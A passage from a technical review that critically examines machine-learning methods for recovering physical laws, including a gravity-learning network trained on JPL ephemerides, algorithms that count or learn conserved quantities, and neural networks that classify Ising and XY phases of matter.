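They would not always be true, however. Magnetic forces between moving charges depend on velocity, and in general they aren't equal and opposite. Electric forces cause a different problem. A particle's charge is not tied to its mass, so each particle would need two numbers. A researcher who gave it only one, as Lemos and colleagues did, would have assumed something that holds for gravity and fails for electricity. With an unknown force, nobody could be sure beforehand which of these assumptions to keep. The paper attributes its success to the assumptions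 but reports no runs with one of them removed, so it is hard to say which were essential. (Transformers without this structure have since predicted orbits accurately without yielding the law.)

### Where the positions came from

Lemos and colleagues describe their data as real, noisy observations, and contrast them with the simulated data of earlier work. They downloaded the data from HORIZONS, an online service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to the service's manual, JPL's *Horizons System* (2022), HORIZONS interpolates the positions of the Sun, planets and moons from pre-computed trajectories. Such a record of positions over time is called an ephemeris.

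*The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) explains that the positions and velocities in JPL's ephemerides come from a "numerically integrated dynamical model". The program starts from estimated positions, velocities and masses, calculates how gravity accelerates every body, and moves the bodies forward step by step. It uses Newton's law of gravity with small corrections from general relativity, and includes the pull of 343 asteroids and the effects of the non-spherical shapes of the Sun, Earth and Moon. JPL then compares the computed orbits with measurements and adjusts the estimates to improve the match, repeating this process as new measurements arrive (JPL, *Description of Orbits and Ephemerides*).

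JPL's *Updating to DE440/441 Planetary Ephemeris (Horizons)* (2021) announced that HORIZONS would switch from DE430/431 in April 2021, and Lemos and colleagues do not state which edition they used. The edition doesn't matter here, because Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, also fitted numerically integrated orbits to observations. JPL handles the moons of other planets slightly differently, computing their orbits with separate software that relies on the planetary ephemeris, and it mentions simpler models for some of them, such as an ellipse that slowly turns.

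The actual measurements are very different from the training data. They include angles between planets and background stars, radio signals from spacecraft, and laser pulses reflected from the Moon. Nobody has measured Neptune's position in three dimensions every half hour for 30 years, and such measurements would have been too noisy to use in this experiment. Folkner and colleagues put the uncertainty in Neptune's position at several thousand kilometres. If each half-hourly position had an independent error of just 1,000 km, an acceleration calculated from three successive positions would be wrong by about 0.8 m/s², roughly a hundred thousand times Neptune's true acceleration. The ephemeris avoids this problem because its errors are smooth. A computed planet may be 1,000 km from the real one, but it still follows the program's law of gravity at every step.

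So the network learned from accelerations that a program had calculated almost entirely from Newton's law. Heeffer complained that BACON's table of sines was computed from the law it was meant to find. That complaint applies here too, but less strongly, because JPL's orbits also had to agree with measurements, and a badly wrong law of gravity would have made that impossible. Folkner and colleagues report that the orbits of the inner planets are accurate to better than a kilometre. Newton's law is therefore a very good approximation for the real solar system as well as for JPL's software.

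The experiment does not show that the method could have found the law from raw measurements. For an unknown force, no ephemeris based on the correct law would exist, so researchers would first have to turn their measurements into trajectories some other way. Kepler showed this is possible when he did it for Mars using only geometry, but much of the discovery would then happen before any network was trained. Laboratory systems are easier because a camera can record positions directly. Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum films, for example, were closer to raw observation than these planetary data.

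### Learning the force as a curve

The origin of the data also affects an approach that makes fewer assumptions. It treats the pull between two bodies as an unknown function of their distance, called an interaction kernel, and fits a flexible curve to it instead of looking for a formula. The method can fit a separate curve for the pull of each body on each other body, so it needs neither the third law nor the bodies' masses. It still assumes that the pull acts along the line between the two bodies and depends only on their distance. In 2021, researchers applied this approach to JPL's ephemerides and compared the resulting model with Newton's law and with relativistic equations of motion.

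Testing against relativity is more demanding than recovering Newton's law because the relativistic corrections are tiny. For Mercury they are around a ten-millionth of the Sun's pull, far below what the network of Lemos and colleagues could detect. Over time they add up and rotate Mercury's elliptical orbit by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. The ephemeris includes this rotation because JPL's equations contain the corrections. A curve that fits the ephemeris better than Newton's law may therefore be reproducing terms that JPL put into its equations, although measurements also support those terms.

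Even a perfect fit to Mercury's orbit would not identify the relativistic law. The corrections in the equation that Folkner and colleagues use depend on the bodies' velocities as well as their distances. For a single orbit, adding to Newton's law a small force that is proportional to 1/r⁴ and doesn't depend on velocity produces the same extra turning. A curve fitted to that orbit could match its turning and still give the wrong force for a body passing the same point at a different speed.

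## Conserved quantities from trajectories alone

Fitting the pull between two bodies as a curve still assumes that the bodies pull on each other. Other methods drop that assumption too and look only for quantities that stay constant while a system moves. Schmidt and Lipson's program searched for these quantities by trying out formulas, but most later methods use a neural network or a geometric argument and look for a formula afterwards, if at all. Their input is a list of states, usually with no information about forces. The test systems are again mostly planets and pendulums.

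### Counting by dimension

The state of a frictionless pendulum is a point on a sheet of paper, with the angle plotted across and the angular velocity plotted upward. If nothing stayed constant, the point could wander over the whole sheet. Because the energy stays constant, the point goes around a single loop. More generally, if a state has N variables and the trajectory eventually fills a surface of dimension d, the number of conserved quantities is

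n = N − d.

For the pendulum this gives 2 − 1 = 1.

A planet moving in a plane has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. Under an inverse-square force it keeps retracing the same ellipse, so its trajectory is a closed curve in the four-dimensional state space. A curve has one dimension, which leaves n = 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. These are the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. The energy sets the length of the ellipse, and the angular momentum then sets how elongated it is.

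Suppose the force is slightly steeper than inverse-square, proportional to 1/r^(2+ε) for small ε. The long axis then turns by about πε radians per orbit. With ε = 0.01, that is 1.8°, or a full turn every 200 orbits. Over thousands of orbits, the planet's path covers a ring around the star. At each point of the ring the planet can have only two velocities, one inward and one outward, so the trajectory fills a two-dimensional surface. That leaves 4 − 2 = 2 conserved quantities, since the direction of the axis is no longer conserved.

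The count therefore depends on how long the record is. Relativity alone would take about three million years to turn Mercury's ellipse through a full circle. A few centuries of data would look like a closed curve and give a count of three, unless the measurements were extremely precise.

### How AI Poincaré measures the dimension

Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *AI Poincaré*, turned this counting rule into an algorithm. The hard part is measuring d from a finite list of points on a curved surface. At very small scales there is little to see except noise, and at large scales a loop spreads out in two directions although it is only a curve. The program works as follows:

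1. It rescales the variables so that the cloud of states has the same spread in every direction. If the states barely spread at all in some direction, a weighted sum of the variables is constant. The program counts that sum as a conserved quantity and sets it aside.
2. In the "walk" step, it adds random noise of typical size L to a state, which usually knocks the state off the surface.
3. In the "pull" step, a neural network moves the point back. Liu and Tegmark train this network to recover the original states from noisy copies. Many states could have produced the same noisy point, so the best the network can do is to output roughly the nearest point on the surface.
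4. It repeats the walk and the pull from one starting state, a thousand or ten thousand times (the paper gives both figures). The resulting points form a small patch of the surface.
5. It finds the perpendicular directions in which the patch spreads and works out each direction's share of the total variance. A patch of a curve spreads in one direction and a patch of a sheet in two. Any direction with a share below 0.1/N counts as a conserved quantity.

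The program does this for a range of noise sizes L and plots the shares against L. Liu and Tegmark call this plot an explained-ratio diagram. The planar orbit has four shares. All four are near 1/4 when L is tiny, because the noise spreads the points equally in all directions, and again when L is around 1, because the points then cover the whole rescaled orbit. At about L = 0.1, three of the shares drop below 0.025, so the program counts three conserved quantities.

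### What it found on five textbook systems

Liu and Tegmark simulated five systems, and the program counted the conserved quantities correctly in all of them. When they repeated the procedure from 100 random starting points on each trajectory, the rounded count was right every time.

| System | State variables | Conserved quantities | Formulas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1 | 1 |
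| Planet in a plane | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | 0 (1 for small swings) |
| Charged particle in a magnetic trap | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Liu and Tegmark got the formulas in the last column by running a separate symbolic regression program, AI Feynman, on the trajectories. They didn't run it on the pull network, so the formulas aren't evidence about what the network contains. AI Feynman found 10 of 13 laws, counting the small-swing energy separately. Four of the ten were the coordinates and velocity components of the three bodies' centre of mass, which step 1 had already found because they are plain averages. AI Feynman missed the full energy of the double pendulum, which Schmidt and Lipson's program had extracted from film twelve years earlier.

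The count of six for three bodies also depends on the reference frame. The position of the centre of mass is constant only if the total momentum is zero, so the six quantities would not all be constant in a frame where the centre of mass moves.

When Liu and Tegmark changed the exponent in the force law by ε, the number of conserved quantities found for the planet fell from three to two after roughly 1/ε orbits, as theory predicts. This is the most convincing result, because a program tuned to return three for planets would have failed the test.

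The double pendulum conserves only energy, but when Liu and Tegmark released both arms from about 65°, their program counted three conserved quantities. The pendulum repeats its motion exactly from that angle, so its trajectory is a closed curve like a planet's. They fairly present this as the discovery of a periodic orbit, but a single closed curve can't show whether every trajectory of the system closes, as for a planet, or only this one. To find out, someone has to run the program again from a different starting angle, which they can do without already knowing the answer.

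### ConservNet and the measured pendulum

A count doesn't give the value of any conserved quantity. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, trained a network called ConservNet to output such a value directly. Its input is a state and its output is a single number F. The training data come in groups, usually one per trajectory, within which the conserved quantity has the same value. For each group, training minimizes

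(spread of F over the states) + |Q − (spread of F over the states plus noise)|.

The first term pushes F to be constant along a trajectory. A network that outputs the same number for every state would satisfy this term, so the second term requires F to vary by a set amount Q when noise moves the states off their trajectory.

With 20 groups of 100 points, ConservNet's output correlated strongly with the true invariant in three made-up systems, a predator–prey model, and a planetary orbit. For the orbit, it found the angular momentum, and it found the energy only after Ha and Jeong supplied new data in which every orbit had the same angular momentum. They suggest that the difference in scale explains this, because the angular momentum in the original data ranged from −2 to 2 and the energy only from −0.2 to 0.2. If so, changing the units could change which law the network finds.

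They also used real measurements from one of the double-pendulum recordings that Schmidt and Lipson had published. They trained the network on the first 6.54 seconds (654 points), and its output stayed nearly constant for the remaining 1.64 seconds. They plotted slices of the output as heatmaps beside slices of the ideal energy and judged the two "similar enough" to suggest the form of the law. They did not extract a formula from this network.

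This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single swing has a single energy, E₀. Both E − E₀ and (E − E₀)(1 + θ²) are zero throughout that swing, but on a swing with any other energy the second function varies with the angle θ. Neither training on one trajectory nor testing on the end of it can distinguish the two functions. Any resemblance to the energy away from the data must come from the network's inductive bias. Schmidt and Lipson's files contain a second recording, which would have been a better test, but Ha and Jeong used only the first.

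### Comparing whole trajectories

*Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić, 2022) uses many trajectories and no neural network. The method treats each trajectory as a cloud of points and measures the distance between two clouds as the least effort needed to move one onto the other. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the clouds are circles, and the distance between two of them is the difference between their radii. A diffusion map then arranges the trajectories so that similar ones lie close together. One conserved quantity distinguishes the trajectories if they line up along a curve, and two if they spread over a sheet.

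The planar orbit test used 400 trajectories of 200 states each. The method returned three coordinates. Two together gave the length and direction of the ellipse's long axis, with R² of about 0.99, and the third gave the angular momentum, with R² of 0.93. The method still found three coordinates when it was given only positions, or when a lot of noise was added.

However, the number of coordinates depends on a cutoff for which ones matter. When Lu and colleagues varied the cutoff, the count was stable at both two and three. A histogram favoured three, but someone who didn't know the answer might have hesitated. They also generated the orbits by drawing energies, angular momenta and orientations evenly from fixed ranges. This gave the method an ideal spread of examples, but it requires already knowing what those quantities are. In a chemical pattern with a single conserved angle, the method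 returned two coordinates, because an angle runs around a circle, which doesn't fit on a line. Lu and colleagues noticed this by looking at the plot.

### Finding one law after another

Neural deflation trains a separate network for each conserved quantity and penalizes each new one for repeating the earlier ones. When the error suddenly jumps, no independent quantity is left. The original version required the equations of motion, but Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2024) adapted it to use only trajectories in *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation*. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves*, a 2025 review, calls this approach more practical. The adapted method first trains a network to output an energy function whose derivatives reproduce the observed motion through Hamilton's equations, so it still assumes Hamiltonian mechanics. It also needs both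 positions and momenta, and time steps small enough to estimate rates of change.

Neural deflation counts only conserved quantities that "commute". Any conserved quantity can replace the energy in Hamilton's equations and generate its own motion, and two quantities commute if each stays constant under the other's motion. Angular momentum generates rotations, which change the direction of a planet's elliptical orbit, so angular momentum and that direction don't commute. A planet moving in a plane can have at most two commuting quantities. A perfect run of neural deflation would therefore correctly return two, while AI Poincaré correctly returns three because it doesn't require the quantities to commute.

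Chen and colleagues report that the method found only one conserved quantity for a chain of six masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs, which conserves both energy and total momentum. The original version of the method also found only one, even when given the true equations.

In their most instructive case, the method counted the conserved quantities correctly even though the first network had learned the wrong system. Six particles that repel each other with an inverse-cube force (the Calogero–Moser system) have six commuting quantities, and the method counted six. But the energy function that the first network had learned contained almost no repulsion. With the settings that Chen and colleagues list, a typical particle moved about 200 units between recorded states, while the repulsion could turn it around only at distances far below one unit, so the data included almost no collisions.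 Six particles that don't interact also have six commuting quantities, their separate momenta, so a test that scored only the count would have missed the error.

### Regression with unknown targets

*Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (Mebratie, Nather and colleagues, 2024) fits a polynomial without using a neural network or a separate formula search. The polynomial should be constant along each trajectory, with a different value for each one. Ordinary regression needs these values as input, but here they are unknown, so the method sets one to 1 and chooses the others to keep the fitted coefficients small.

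The method needs very little data. For the Hénon–Heiles system, a standard model of a star moving in a galaxy, it failed with 200 points but found the energy with 300. The energy is a cubic polynomial in four variables, which has 35 coefficients. The coefficients it found were slightly off, and a further step that uses the equations of motion made them exact.

The user has to choose the degree of the polynomial and add any other functions that the law might contain. For a chain of coupled pendulums, Mebratie and colleagues added sines and cosines while "pretending that we did not know" the energy. Sines and cosines are a reasonable guess for pendulums, but for an unfamiliar system there may be no obvious functions to add.

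The methods also differ in the data they need:

| Method | Sampling | Time stamps | Starting conditions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Poincaré | One trajectory of 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps that covers its surface | Unused | One run gives a count | Found the linear three-body laws with noise up to about 0.01 |
| ConservNet | 2,000 points in groups; 654 points for the real pendulum | Unused | A second law needs runs that share the value of the first | Beat a rival network on noisy data |
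| Optimal transport | 200 to 1,000 trajectories, each covering its surface | Unused | Must vary in every quantity of interest | Correct count for the pendulum and the planet with heavy noise |
| Neural deflation | 50 to 1,500 short runs | Small, equal steps | Random, over a wide region | Simulations without added noise |
| Indeterminate regression | 40 to 600 points, evenly spaced along each path | Unused | A second law needs runs that share the value of the first | A penalty on large coefficients is meant to limit it |

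"Unused" is slightly generous, because measuring a velocity usually requires timing the positions.

### What "no model" still includes

Liu and Tegmark write that AI Poincaré does not require "any domain knowledge or even a physical model" of how the trajectories arose. It needs no knowledge of the forces, but its count of conserved quantities depends on the choice of variables. For the planet's closed orbit, the original four variables, two of position and two of velocity, give 4 − 1 = 3. The position coordinates alone give 2 − 1 = 1, and adding the two components of acceleration to the original four gives 6 − 1 = 5. The two extra "conserved quantities" are the force law itself, which ties the acceleration to the position on every orbit. The rule counts every relation among the variables, and Liu and Tegmark mention that in a video it would count a pixel that is always black. Three is the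 right answer only if someone has already decided that positions and velocities make up the state. Researchers have also tried to find suitable state variables from raw video. The transport method is less affected by this problem, since a relation that holds on every trajectory doesn't help to tell trajectories apart.

Conserved quantities are also never unique. If E stays constant, so do E², 5E + 2 and, when the angular momentum L is also constant, E + 3L. ConservNet, for example, returned about 0.3 times one of the invariants that Ha and Jeong had made up. Liu and Tegmark had to set the conserved quantity to 1 and 2 on two chosen trajectories to get a definite formula. Physicists prefer E to E² partly because E, unlike E², adds across separate systems, but none of these methods looks for that property.

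Non-uniqueness can also lead to counting too many conserved quantities. In *Discovering conservation laws from data for control*, Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2018) choose a library of candidate terms, estimate rates of change from the data, and find every weighted sum of terms that stays constant. They take the number of linearly independent sums as the number of conserved quantities. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, x² + v² is constant. If the library contains x², v², x⁴, x²v² and v⁴, then (x² + v²)² is also such a sum, and one law is counted as two. The correct criterion is that no counted quantity is a function of the others, which neural deflation tries to enforce.

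The counting rule also fails if a trajectory doesn't cover its surface. A pendulum with strong friction swings a few times and stops. Its trajectory is a short, one-dimensional spiral, so the rule gives one conserved quantity even though the pendulum steadily loses energy. By the flow-box theorem, there are N − 1 quantities that stay constant for a while near any state where a system is moving, whatever its equations. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) contrasts these local constants with global ones in its title. A short record may not be enough to distinguish the two.

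### Checks that do not need the answer

Many of the scores above require the true formula, so they cannot be used on an unknown system. Examples are the correlation with the true energy, the comparison of a heatmap with the ideal one, and Liu and Tegmark's criterion that a formula is correct if its coefficients match the known law to within 3%.

Anyone can check whether a proposed quantity stays constant on a trajectory that was not used in the search. In Liu and Tegmark's test, a formula for a planet's energy, scaled to equal 1 and 2 on the two training orbits, gave 1.35 ± 0.04 on a third. Mebratie and colleagues' method always returns a candidate, and they accept it only if its relative variation along each trajectory is small enough. Adding a large enough constant to any function makes its relative variation tiny, so a candidate's value must also differ clearly between trajectories. *Prediction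 Is Not Physics* (2026) builds this requirement into training with a term that keeps the network from giving the same output everywhere, and treats the search for a formula as a separate diagnostic.

Checking the learned quantities on the original trajectories might also have exposed the Calogero–Moser error. In one simulated run that Chen and colleagues published, two particles collide and swap their momenta of −66.8 and 127.7. A quantity learned from a model without collisions would jump at that moment, unless it happened to depend on all the particles in the same way.

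*Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers* (Doshi, 2025) makes this kind of check a separate stage. One network learns the motion from noisy trajectories, a transformer proposes formulas, and a numerical verifier tests them. Doshi reports much better results than methods that search the trajectories directly, but the tests again used standard physical systems. A year earlier, Mebratie and colleagues had remarked that this line of work had only "discovered" well-known textbook examples.

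Tests of specificity are rarer. Ha and Jeong trained ConservNet on random numbers with no invariant. The network fitted its training data but did badly on new data, so the failure was obvious. This is a useful control but an easy one. A pendulum with slight friction would be harder, because its energy is almost constant. *From Data to Laws* (2026), which claims discovery "without false positives" in its subtitle, includes systems that lose energy among its nine simulated test cases. It scores constancy along trajectories separately from agreement with the known formula, and only the constancy score would be available for a new system.

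The number of conserved quantities can also show that a formula search is incomplete. For the planet, AI Poincaré counted three and AI Feynman found formulas for two, so even a researcher unfamiliar with Kepler's work would have known to look for a third.

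## Order parameters in networks that classify phases of matter

Most methods for conserved quantities look for the quantity directly. Physicists who study phases of matter have often instead trained a network on an ordinary task, such as sorting snapshots of a material into two phases, and then examined the network to see which physical quantity it computes. The known answer is the order parameter, which for a magnet is the magnetization.

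### The Ising model

The usual test system is the two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site of a square grid has a spin s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Neighbouring spins that agree lower the energy:

E = −Σ sᵢsⱼ, summed over all neighbouring pairs.

At temperature T, a given snapshot of the grid occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), with T measured in units of the coupling between neighbours. The magnetization m is the average of all the spins. In the cold, most spins agree and m is close to +1 or −1. In the heat, up and down spins cancel. On an infinite grid, the magnetization disappears at exactly

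T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

The change is steep. At T = 2.2 the magnetization still has a size of about 0.78, and above 2.269 it is zero.

To train a classifier, a researcher simulates snapshots at many temperatures and labels each one "ordered" if its temperature was below 2.269 and "disordered" if it was above. The network receives only the label and the grid of +1s and −1s.

### Three neurons, then two

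Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a fully connected network this way, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons that each had a separate weight for every spin. The network classified 94% of new snapshots correctly on a 10 × 10 grid and up to 99% on a 40 × 40 grid. A perfect score is impossible because the same snapshot can occur on both sides of the critical temperature.

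To explain how the network might work, they designed a version with three hidden neurons and set its weights by hand. Each neuron adds up all the spins with equal weights, which gives it the magnetization, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on a small threshold ε:

- A outputs 1 if m > ε.
- B outputs 1 if m < −ε.
- C outputs 1 if m > −ε.

The score for "ordered" is 2A + B − C, and the score for "disordered" is −2A − 2B + C. If most spins point up, A and C are both 1, so "ordered" scores 1 and "disordered" scores −1. If most point down, only B is 1, and the scores are 1 and −2. If the spins cancel, only C is 1, and the scores are −1 and 1, so "disordered" has the higher score. Carrasquilla and Melko also trained three neurons from random weights, and the input to each one became roughly a linear function of m, as in their design.

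They found better evidence on a triangular lattice, where each spin has six neighbours and the critical temperature is 4/ln 3 ≈ 3.641. When they gave the 100-neuron network snapshots from this lattice without retraining it, its output switched from ordered to disordered at 3.636. A network that had only learned what a square lattice looks like near its critical temperature of 2.269 would not be expected to get this right.

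Kim and Kim (2018), in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality*, examined the weights of a trained network with 50 hidden neurons. The active neurons gave nearly the same weight to every spin, either all positive or all negative, and the others had weights near zero. Kim and Kim therefore kept just two neurons, one receiving m and the other −m, and trained only two parameters. Extrapolating this network's results to an infinite grid gave a critical temperature of 2.267, compared with 2.266 for Carrasquilla and Melko's 100-neuron network.

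Because Kim and Kim set the equal weights themselves, the two-neuron network could compute only the magnetization. Its success shows that the magnetization is enough for the task. The evidence that training produces the magnetization comes from the 50-neuron network. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) does not make this distinction, and describes Kim and Kim as having verified that the two-neuron network learns the magnetization by inspecting that network.

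Even in the 50-neuron network, the result depended on how strongly Kim and Kim penalized large weights during training. When they made the penalty weak, the pattern of equal weights faded, and the network's estimates of the critical temperature on square and triangular lattices became unreliable. It still classified about 95% of square-lattice snapshots correctly. The change in the network's internal structure was therefore visible in tests on the triangular lattice but not in its accuracy on the original task.

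Training did have to find the threshold. On a finite grid, the magnetization at the critical temperature is above zero and falls with the grid's width L as L^(−1/8). *Emergence of a finite-size-scaling function in the supervised learning* (Kim and Kim, 2020) reduces the network to a single adjustable threshold and derives that training makes this threshold shrink at the same rate as L grows. The exponent is 1/8 for both square and triangular lattices, which explains why the classifier transfers. In three dimensions the exponent is about 0.518. When Kim and Kim applied the two-neuron network, with its two-dimensional scaling, to a cubic grid, it gave a critical temperature of 4.47 instead of 4.51. The output curves for different grid sizes also no longer crossed at one temperature, so someone who didn't know the right value could still have noticed a problem.

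### Restricting what the network can see

Inspecting weights works when they form an obvious pattern. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, built a "correlation probing" network that gives up its formula more readily. It has three stages:

1. A small network looks at one patch of the grid at a time and outputs a number for each patch. The size of the patch is its receptive field.
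2. The numbers are averaged over the whole grid, which discards all information about position.
3. A second small network turns the average into a probability for each phase.

Wetzel and Scherzer shrank the patch until performance fell. On 28 × 28 Ising grids, the validation loss (an error score that is 0.693 for random guessing) was 0.023 when the patch covered the whole grid, practically zero when it covered two neighbouring spins, and 0.19 when it covered a single spin.

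The small patches make the formula easy to find. A function of one spin has only two possible inputs, +1 and −1, so it can be written as a + bs. Its average over the grid is a + bm, where m is the magnetization, so the single-spin network can only use m. When Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the network's output (before its conversion to a probability) against the size of m, they got a straight line. Any function of two spins has the form a + bs₁ + cs₂ + ds₁s₂. The single-spin terms again give the magnetization, which they already knew to be less informative, so the two-spin network's improvement had to come from the product s₁s₂. The average of this product over neighbouring pairs is the energy per spin, apart from a constant factor.

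They then tried the method on SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the force that binds quarks. In one of its phases quarks are confined, and in the other they are free. Simulations use a four-dimensional grid of space and time, where each link between neighbouring points carries four numbers, a, b, c and d. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, which multiplies together the links along the time direction. Wetzel and Scherzer's grid had only two time steps, so at each point in space the loop is

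2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁),

where 0 and 1 stand for the two steps. The network still classified almost perfectly when its patch was a single point in space at both time steps, but it failed with only one time step. That left 32 numbers per patch. Wetzel and Scherzer trained a new network on these patches and fitted its output with a general quadratic formula, which has 561 terms. The four products in the Polyakov loop had coefficients of 7.38, −7.23, −7.30 and −7.46. The smaller terms that they print are all below 0.3.

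This is more impressive than finding the magnetization, because simply averaging the inputs would not give the Polyakov loop. But the set-up helped. With eight time steps, the loop would be an eighth-degree formula, and a general formula of that degree in the 128 numbers of the patch has about two trillion terms. Wetzel and Scherzer also started every simulation with identical links, which they say biased the samples. The loop can be positive or negative in the free phase, and this start favoured one sign. If both signs had been equally common, the average loop would have been strongly positive in half of the free-phase samples and strongly negative in the other half, with the confined samples in between. The last steps of the method relied on a single cut-off on the average loop, which could not have separated the phases in that case.

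### Why the energy classifies better

In the Ising test, the energy separated the phases much better than the magnetization did. Some of the gap probably came from the simulation. Wetzel and Scherzer trained at temperatures of 1.5 or below and 3 or above. In equilibrium, on a grid of this size, the size of the magnetization is about 0.99 at 1.5 and typically around 0.1 at 3, so a threshold should separate the two groups almost perfectly. The most likely explanation for the loss of 0.19 is that some cold snapshots were stuck with a large block of up spins beside a large block of down spins, which can happen when a simulation changes one spin at a time, as theirs did. Such a snapshot has a low magnetization, but its energy is also low because most neighbours agree.

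In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) included snapshots like these in their training data because they wanted the network to learn the energy. They also chose a convolutional network, whose small sliding filters make it easy to compare neighbouring spins. They report that every neuron in the final layer tracked either the energy or its negative. Their choice of data and architecture determined which of the two quantities the network learned.

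There is also a more basic reason to expect a network to learn the energy. The probability of a snapshot depends only on its energy and the temperature, so once the energy is known, nothing else in the snapshot gives information about the temperature. Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, trained networks to classify snapshots by temperature instead of phase, and the reasoning applies directly to that task. It also applies to phase labels, because the label depends only on the temperature. The ideal classifier for the Ising task therefore computes the energy, even though the order parameter is the magnetization.

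Kashiwa and colleagues tested two networks on identifying the correct temperature from 20 options. A fully connected network, which had learned the magnetization (the order parameter), was correct 16.8% of the time. A convolutional network, which had learned the energy, was correct 35.9% of the time. The theoretical maximum was 40.1%, and the researchers attribute the shortfall partly to limited data and the very small number of hidden neurons.

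The magnetization is still more useful than the energy for finding phase transitions. At the critical temperature, the energy per spin is −1.41 on the square lattice and −2 on the triangular one, so a threshold on the energy would not carry over from one lattice to the other, although Carrasquilla and Melko's classifier did.

### Disguising the magnetization

The magnetization may be too easy a target because it is just the average of the inputs. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, designed a test to address this. They choose a random sign τ for each site and multiply every snapshot by this pattern, called a gauge. The gauge is the same for every snapshot, and the network is never given it. The physics, including the critical temperature, does not change, but an ordered snapshot now looks like random noise and its average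 spin is near zero. The order parameter becomes the generalized magnetization, which is the average of each spin s multiplied by its site's τ. To find it, a network has to learn from many snapshots which sites have the same τ.

Morishita and Todo used 64 × 64 grids, with nine temperatures as labels. Eight were above the critical temperature and the ninth was just below it. They left out colder snapshots because those are almost copies of τ. The table compares their results with those of Kashiwa and colleagues (top row).

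| Data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 temperatures | 16.8%, magnetization | 35.9%, energy | 40.1% |
| Plain, 9 temperatures | 21.3%, magnetization | 95.7%, energy | 99.2% |
| Disguised, 9 temperatures | 21.5%, generalized magnetization | 94.2%, energy | 99.2% |

The fully connected network's accuracy was guaranteed to stay the same. Flipping the sign of one spin throughout the data has the same effect as flipping the signs of the weights attached to it, and random starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so training on disguised data is statistically the same as training on plain data. The test is therefore less demanding than it looks, but it does answer the sceptic's objection. A fully connected network has no built-in preference for adding up all the spins with the same sign, so the equal weights that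 Kim and Kim saw must have come from the data.

The disguise makes the task harder for a convolutional network, because each filter applies the same weights across the whole grid. Morishita and Todo's network still succeeded because its next layer had a separate weight for each position, so it could learn which neighbours should agree and which should differ. Wetzel and Scherzer's small-patch networks average over all positions and would lose nearly all the signal, since the agreeing and differing pairs would cancel.

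Morishita and Todo also tried to recover the disguise from the trained weights in 1,000 training runs, which gives a rare direct measure of sensitivity. From the fully connected network, they recovered all 4,096 signs, up to an overall flip, in more than 75% of runs. In some of the other runs, about 2,000 signs were wrong, no better than chance, and the networks had not extracted the generalized magnetization. From the convolutional network, they recovered the full pattern of agreeing and differing neighbours in more than 90% of runs. A researcher who trained only one network and found nothing might therefore just have been unlucky with its starting weights.

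### Vortices that the network did not need

In the XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane. This model has a phase transition at a temperature of about 0.893, but on an infinite grid its magnetization is zero at every temperature above absolute zero. The transition instead involves vortices, points around which the arrows turn through a full circle. Below the transition temperature, vortices are tightly bound in pairs whose two members rotate in opposite directions, and above it these pairs break up.

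Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, trained a convolutional network on the arrows' angles, using grids up to 64 × 64. It classified the phases accurately, but its estimates of the transition temperature showed no clear trend as the grids grew. They suspected the network was using the magnetization, which is not zero on a finite grid. At the transition, the magnetization falls only as L^(−1/8), where L is the grid's width, so it would remain in any practical simulation. Making the grid a thousand times wider would reduce it by a factor of just 2.4.

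To check, they used learning by confusion, which trains a separate network for each of many proposed transition temperatures, with the data labeled as above or below that temperature. If the phases really differ, accuracy should peak at the true transition, as well as being high at both ends of the range, where nearly all the labels are the same. Networks trained on the raw angles showed no peak at the true transition. For 64 × 64 grids, accuracy was above 98.5% for every proposed temperature below the true one. This is what one would expect if the networks were using the magnetization, which changes steadily with temperature and so allows a threshold anywhere. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the accuracy curves and not from the networks' neurons.

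When Beach and colleagues calculated the vortices beforehand and gave them to the network, its estimates approached the correct temperature on larger grids. But this gives the network the concept that a discovery method would need to find. Even with the vortices as input, the confusion method peaked at a temperature of about 1.0 instead of 0.89. Beach and colleagues also designed a network that could learn vortices from raw angles, and found that detecting vortices did not necessarily give the best accuracy, especially on grids of fewer than about 1,000 spins.

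Carrasquilla and Melko encountered a similar problem with the Ising gauge theory, whose ordered phase has no conventional order parameter. A convolutional network separated its lowest-energy states from random ones with 100% accuracy. They made new test snapshots, some that violated the local rules every lowest-energy state obeys, and others that kept most of those rules but disrupted the large-scale structure that physicists care about. The network depended only on the local rules. This test is more direct than comparing accuracies, but someone must first think of both kinds of structure.

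### What the labels and temperatures give away

Carrasquilla and Melko, like Kim and Kim, labelled their snapshots using the exact critical temperature, so recovering 2.267 for the square lattice is not a discovery. The triangular lattice is a fairer test because its critical temperature was not used in the labels, but this test still requires a solved system with the same critical exponents as the unsolved one.

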